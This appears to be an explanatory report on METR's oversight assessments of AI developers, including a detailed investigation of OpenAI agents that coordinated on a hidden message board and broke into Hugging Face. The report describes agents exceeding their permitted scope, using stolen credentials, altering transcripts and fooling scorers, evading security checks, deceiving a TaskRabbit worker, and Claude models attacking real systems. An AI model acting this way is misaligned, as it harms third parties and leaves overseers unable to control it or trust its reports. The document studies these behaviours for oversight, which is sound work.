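Test tasks can't measure how fast a company's research is moving or what its agents do in an ordinary working week. In its November 2025 progress report, METR therefore planned to assess each developer as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. It intended to use evidence of AI's effects in the real world, tests of the most advanced models, extrapolation, and information it requested from the companies.

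### Why a test at release is not enough

Developers use their strongest models internally first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall. A developer may run such a model on company code and computers for months before launch, and some models never launch. An assessor who examines the company at fixed intervals can study whichever models are in use at the time.

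Much of the relevant evidence also comes from the ordinary work agents do inside the company. If an agent deletes a log overnight to hide a mistake, the company may find out, but an evaluator testing the same model separately will not. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes an assessment that covers a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities. METR also wants assessors to check whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment, which requires knowing how the developer trained the model.

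### The Frontier Risk Report

METR first tried this approach in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could use in the public report.

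METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps running without anyone at the company knowing or agreeing. For example, an agent with access to a company's computing cluster might start copies of itself and label them as a routine experiment. METR grouped its evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. In one challenge, agents tried to hack METR's own infrastructure. In another, they had to find a way to mimic sunlight. METR found that agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. One of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, which METR developed with Epoch AI, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different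 programming language without seeing the source code. Agents did this for programs that would take people weeks.

The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do. This matters for a rogue deployment because, although starting unauthorised copies is mostly an engineering problem, keeping them running requires predicting where security staff will look and what will make them suspicious.

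To study motive, METR collected incidents from developers' published reports, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests. It rated each incident for overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a restricted test environment. Deceptiveness is how much the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. METR also considered what behaviour the companies' training might have rewarded. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour.

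METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to complete the task or appear to have done so. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The evidence of overreach is stronger than the evidence that agents did not seek power, because an agent that sought power and hid it well would not appear among the incidents. Overreach alone could start a rogue deployment. An agent that needed more computing power to finish a task might start unauthorised copies of itself, though it would have little reason to keep them running once the task was done.

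The companies' safeguards against misbehaving agents caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one if the company actively investigated, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR gave no probability that agents would start a rogue deployment. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

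The report focused on agents intentionally causing harm within an AI company, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts about it. That leaves out criminals who use a released model and agents that do damage on a customer's computers. The conclusion also doesn't extend to developers that did not take part, such as xAI and DeepSeek. METR tried not to invite comparisons among the four developers that did, so readers can't tell which of them had the highest risk.

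### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

In October 2026 METR again examined the danger of misaligned agents, this time by reviewing a company's own argument. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic based the new rating on eight main claims. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm in secret. It also judged that known misalignment was unlikely to do much harm, and that severe, pervasive undiscovered misalignment was very unlikely. For hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic claimed only that the expected harm was low.

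Four lines of evidence support the claim that undiscovered pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely": Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Individually, none supports more than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is reasonable if they are independent. If each cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, all four would cut the odds to 1/81 of their original value. But if all four depended on the assumption that a misaligned model would reveal its misalignment, the odds might fall only to about a third. Anthropic acknowledged a related weakness, that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

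In METR's response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

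METR and Anthropic therefore agreed on the rating but not on how well the evidence supported it. This disagreement matters for later models. If Anthropic had good evidence that its training produced well-aligned models, that evidence might still apply to a somewhat more capable successor trained in the same way. But an argument from limited capability weakens as models become more capable, even if the next model is no more inclined to misbehave.

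### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

How long limited capability remains reassuring depends on how fast models improve. METR studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and AI use. They also had staff surveys and Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results.

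METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement was less precise than this interval suggests. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, a restriction that AP left out when it reported the finding. Models' judgement on open-ended work may have improved at a different rate.

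Including the newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had given in an earlier system card. It also made it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single large step and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz wrote that someone looking only at public models could make that argument.

Other choices lowered the estimate. METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1, or almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for this drop. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores may be a poor guide to Anthropic's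 progress.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Models might also improve faster because a company trains them with more computing power. Todd (2026) considered this possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, before METR published its assessment. He calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Higher revenue pays for more computing power, which could speed up progress even if AI did none of the research.

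METR could check this explanation against Anthropic's internal data. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this figure very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025.

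Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that METR's findings imply AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 of the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, for a total of about 1.7 times the old rate.

The amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce would be a poor substitute for METR's approach. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026. It said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because the number of lines does not measure the quality of the code.

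Even if all the extra code were useful, researchers would not be eight times as productive, because they also do other work. In July 2026, METR (2026) gave a formula for the effect of faster coding on a researcher's total output:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

U is the factor by which the researcher's output rises, g is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results.

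Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding, and AI now makes her coding eight times as fast. If σ is close to 1, the formula reduces to U = g^β, so her output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If σ is close to 0, extra code is nearly useless without a matching amount of other work, and her output rises by a factor of only about 1.8.

When researchers' output increases, AI progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, gives a best guess that people working four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. It estimates, with low confidence, that they were actually working about 1.55 times as fast. By the same conversion, November's figure of 1.7 would mean Anthropic's researchers were working almost four times as fast. Either AI's contribution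 had grown enormously in seven months, or at least one of these estimates was badly wrong.

### Whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold

The precise size of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and automation could plausibly explain the increase. Based on METR's assessment, she thought Anthropic had already reached it. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

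Anthropic's private assessment was closer to Cotra's view than its public assessment was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

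The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3, so the measurements cannot show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. The outcome then depends on whether Anthropic has to show that it has not reached the threshold or waits for proof that it has.

METR had already found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence on this subject when it reviewed the company's previous risk report in May. That report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

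### Forecasts based on the assessment

The assessment led several forecasters to expect full automation of AI research much sooner. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI rapidly taking over AI research. Lifland and colleagues at the project concluded that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of that scenario.

All the forecasters in the group now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the group's earliest, gave this a 50% chance before 2029.

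Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's findings | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's ability to choose good research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

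The earliest date depends most directly on METR's estimate, which had surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. When a noisy measurement disagrees this strongly with a forecast, measurement error may explain part of the difference.

The low end of METR's range would be much less surprising. If progress were 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.24. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Errors in METR's estimate would affect the later dates in the table less. However, the automation figures and staff impressions also come from Anthropic, the company METR studied, and the staff may be overestimating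 their gains.

Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thought full automation of AI research might be less than a year away, but noted that the estimates could be wrong or unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress. METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

These forecasts depend on whether improvement on well-specified tasks carries over to judgement. A company can't replace its researchers with agents that write excellent code but choose the wrong experiments. METR's estimate does not cover work that requires this judgement, and the Frontier Risk Report found agents markedly weaker at strategic judgement. Forecasters therefore need separate evidence that judgement is improving fast enough, or a reason to think that agents can make up for poor judgement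 by running many more experiments.

### What each assessment could and could not see

The three assessments used very different evidence. The Frontier Risk Report covered four companies but only one month. The acceleration assessment covered one company in much more depth. For the October review, which Jurkovic and colleagues described as relatively lightweight, METR used only Anthropic's internal report.

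| Assessment | Evidence a test of one model could not supply | What METR still could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Private incidents and the use of agents at four companies | Misbehaviour that nobody had noticed, and developers that did not take part |
| Review of Anthropic's argument on misalignment | Anthropic's full internal reasoning about its models | The transcripts and internal systems behind that reasoning |
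| Acceleration at Anthropic | Unreleased models' scores alongside data on computing power and staff | How fast research would have gone without AI |

In its October review, METR could find gaps in Anthropic's argument, but it would have needed to examine the underlying records itself to establish whether Anthropic had described its incidents fully or chosen representative examples. Anthropic later agreed to give outside evaluators more access, and METR expects to work there under different terms in future.

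The acceleration assessment has a different weakness. METR could compare Anthropic's progress before and after October 2025, but not with the progress the company would have made in the same year without AI. Its 80% figure is therefore a judgement about what else could have caused the change. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

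METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, so it could not freely test whether those models' research ability had improved as much as their benchmark scores. Tests chosen by METR would help answer that question, even in an assessment of the whole company. Another evaluator could repeat METR's tests on a public model, but would need Anthropic's permission to see the data required to check the acceleration estimate.

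## Investigating an incident: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. Unlike METR's evaluations, the incident was not set up to study misbehaviour, so the investigators had to rely on whatever evidence the agents had left behind.

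### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. A program can have a real flaw that gives an attacker no way to reach the flag, and ExploitGym's developers could not always identify these cases. They estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that for 198 of the tasks (22%), none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer. If the developers' estimate is right, models must have cheated to get some of their earlier "correct" answers. Of the tasks that agents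 later discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but they could all install software from the same internal package repository, a server that stores copies of programs. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

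### How the agents began working together

On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in the repository, where other agents could read it. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on what METR calls an unsanctioned message board.

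Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check each transcript for use of the intended flaw, as well as checking the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such transcript check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags alone. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find it in their transcripts and disqualify them.

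The agents therefore put a great deal of effort into fooling a check that did not exist. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent began assigning work to others, and the investigators estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to it. Different groups of agents tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, alter their own records and interfere with the scoring. As far as the investigators could tell, none had found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July.

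Some agents risked their own tasks to help the others. One agreed to try something that might crash it and promised to report the result, but the others never heard from it again. Another hesitated before a similar experiment, and a third urged it to go ahead because the result would "save hundreds". The investigators believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even with much more time. They also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

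### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another AI model's attempts at similar tasks, and asked whether anyone had login credentials. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board.

Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and the group spread through the company's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 server processes, gained administrator-level access to parts of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*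 (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% joined, though some may have done so only briefly. But few agents found the board. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them.

The attack had lost most of its force before Hugging Face stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think something outside the agents' control ended these runs, but they do not know what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

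Hugging Face published a technical timeline later that month, which Willison (2026) called extremely detailed. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying it recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. Hugging Face attributed them to "an autonomous AI agent" running on a combination of OpenAI models. The investigators needed OpenAI's records to learn that hundreds of agents had divided up the work and what those agents had hoped to find.

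### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the agents received, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they worked together, and whether the test contributed to the behaviour. The investigators planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice. Over the three visits, they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

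OpenAI selected about 80 transcripts for the first visit and added about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. The investigators received the full archive of the message board only late on the last day. It contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to send. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages.

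On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the archive and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writer of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so the investigators' draft at the time could have missed most of the attack.

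For the third visit, OpenAI supplied all 1,196 transcripts of the two models' ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the message board. This selection was better than the earlier one because nobody had to decide which agents were important. With the earlier transcripts, some of which were also in the new set, the investigators had about 1,300, all including the agents' raw chains of thought.

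The investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a particular agent, but could not trace the remaining one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The sample is small but supports the first figure reasonably well. If the agents' true share were only 95%, the investigators would have traced 99 or more of the 100 messages about 4% of the time.

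Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too long for the three investigators to read in full. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. They ran twelve searches over the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or considering whether to warn them. The model picked out relevant passages and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. Other agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol wrote up the results, and the investigators read selected messages and passages themselves.

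The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which the investigators needed to put events in order. They estimated these times from moments when an agent saw the current time. When they tested the estimates by hiding known times and predicting them, the median error was 12 seconds, but a few estimates were off by much more, one by about nine hours. The order of the main events is therefore fairly reliable, but claims about which of two agents had an idea first are less reliable.

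The investigators revised their findings when they got better data on their third visit. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was part of the names of two agents. They also learned that some agents had altered their records, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

### Why the agents attacked

To study the agents' motives, the investigators selected 100 that joined the attack during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and record every reason each agent gave.

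| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

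The model also classified each agent's main reason as learning about the scorer for around 60% of them, and as finding solutions or records of other attempts for roughly 30%. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer.

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) gave a different motive, writing that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Its technical report in August again described agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. But an OpenAI blog post published the same day as the report also described agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had obtained the correct flag, because they were worried about the scorer.

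METR's explanation fits the events better. Many of the agents could already produce their flag and were confident that their task had no proper solution, so they had little reason to steal one. However, the two motives are hard to separate, because an agent that wanted records of other attempts might have been looking for an answer, clues about scoring, or both. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The sample also includes only agents that joined after others had found a way in, and the few that started the attack may have had different reasons.

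METR also observed that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". The table gives less support to this observation, since only about a fifth of the agents gave it as a reason for joining the attack. Better evidence comes from the experiments in which agents risked their own tasks for information that only others could use.

### Whether the agents knew it was out of scope

The agents' instructions made clear that they should use only the specified flaw. The investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was not part of the task, and found no agent that had concluded it was. One agent acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

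The investigators based this finding on only 10 to 30 transcripts, some of them from the early set that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. That is enough to show that many agents understood what they were doing, but not to estimate what share of the 700 did.

Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. METR describes one agent that refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes others that declined. Another agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using stolen credentials. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Such cases were rare, and neither METR nor OpenAI says how many agents stayed out for ethical reasons.

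The investigators searched all of their transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered warning a human, but none that tried. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Several treated the message board as the authority to consult. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation.

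### What the agents tried to hide

At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and agents succeeded in altering parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. In every case they saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. The agents showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought, even though a scorer that could read the whole transcript would have seen those too.

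Agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because a check was blocking their next step. They reasoned much less often about how to hide from people. In the clearest examples, agents gave malicious material harmless-sounding descriptions so that Hugging Face would not notice it.

OpenAI agreed that there was little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, but its description of the altered records differs from METR's. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, while the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. These statements could both be true if the transcripts were not the logs OpenAI meant, but neither account explains the difference. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so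 they could not raise the question in their own.

### Gaps in the evidence

Some of the agents' activity is missing from the records. Many transcripts lack short stretches because the agent's computing environment had restarted, and some end too early. The agents also communicated outside the main board, although the investigators believe this was a small minority of the relevant traffic. The investigators did not carefully study the answers the agents submitted, so their report does not establish how the cheating ended.

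The agents could also have changed the evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages, but did not see any succeed. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the archive, but could not rule it out. They also could not rule out changes to the transcripts that were skilful enough to leave no trace. They thought this unlikely because they would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate skill, not just crude experiments.

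The investigators had no access to the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model's agents had written, but they could not run the model again to test, for example, whether it would still have joined the attack if its task had been solvable.

The analysis was weakened by its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading and was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They also found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and had labelled the change as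 harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

The analysis agents also made more ordinary errors. One left out a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

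These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The message archive, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own records all support the conclusion that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much less well supported, because it depends on rare and possibly subtle passages being found by a model whose descriptions of deceptive behaviour were sometimes too charitable.

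### What OpenAI's account adds

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of its data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period, from April to 20 July. It shows that agents had been leaving one another messages since at least 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked others for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours around that time.

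OpenAI then missed further chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the repository as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, heavy use by agents knocked out the repository. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The managers handling the outage did not know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings.

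OpenAI was also slow to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to agents that had gained administrator access to part of its own research systems. It did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

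METR's and OpenAI's accounts disagree on some details of the attack. METR reports that the agent searching for Hugging Face credentials on 10 July found two that worked, while OpenAI counts 14. The accounts also place the start of the message board about seven hours apart, probably because they define the start differently. PHASEONE10841 had experimented with the repository for about seven hours before posting its first message.

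OpenAI also examined how the models had learned to behave this way, which was outside the scope of the investigators' work. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common. Training sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one case, an agent assigned to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score.

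These findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. The scale of the attack was new, but OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring chains of thought, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after the incident, so success on the same transcripts is weaker evidence that they would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

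## Judging what an incident shows about a model

One incident can prove that a model is able to do something, but it is much weaker evidence of how often or why the model would do it. The best-known example comes from METR's first evaluation, in 2023, when GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and lied about being human.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In the version of the story that spread, an AI encountered a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block automated programs) and decided by itself to trick a person into solving it. METR's own account of the evaluation, *The TaskRabbit example*, describes a much more guided process.

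In the prompt, the evaluators told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use a paid solving service called 2Captcha, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account there. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a debit card with $250, and a false name, Mary Brown. The model had no browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page in text.

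The worker opened the account, but logging in required another CAPTCHA. The model reasoned that it could delegate this to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that step with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then asked the worker for help again.

The model came up with the lie itself. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle, but by then the CAPTCHA had timed out, and the researcher ended the run before the model had logged in.

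METR helped the model because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond those of current models. The run is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie to get past an obstacle. It is not evidence that GPT-4 would have thought of hiring someone. It is also weak evidence that GPT-4 generally tends to lie, because the evaluators had already given it a false human identity. METR no longer helped stuck agents in its next study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023).

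### Questions to ask about an incident

The TaskRabbit story became misleading because people retold it without mentioning the prompt or the researcher's help. Similar omissions can distort any report of a misbehaving agent.

| Question | What goes wrong if nobody asks it | Answer for GPT-4 and TaskRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| What did people tell the model and give it? | Part of the instructions looks like the model's own idea | Hiring a human was the assigned task |
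| Did anyone help it? | The model gets credit for human ideas or skill | A researcher operated the browser and rewrote one step |
| How many runs were there in all? | A rare accident looks like a habit, or a habit looks like an accident | METR described one run and gave no total |
| How did anyone notice the case? | The cases that people find and publish seem to be the only ones | A researcher was taking part in the run |
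| Does it happen again in the same situation? | Luck determines how good or bad the model looks | Unknown |
| What would the model do elsewhere? | A reaction to one unusual setup looks like a general trait | Unknown |

One success is enough to establish a capability if it was really the model's own, but establishing a propensity requires a rate and a description of the conditions in which it applies. For example, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe attempts to evade monitoring in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from one collection of coding work and in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from another. Any one of the roughly 95 sessions with such attempts would prove that coding agents can make them, but neither percentage describes coding agents in general.

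### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. In each test, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden "flag". According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

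| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its assigned target shut down, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |
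| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and, in one run, deleted a user account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, failed to end the task, and broke into a third party's machine | Part of the exercise |

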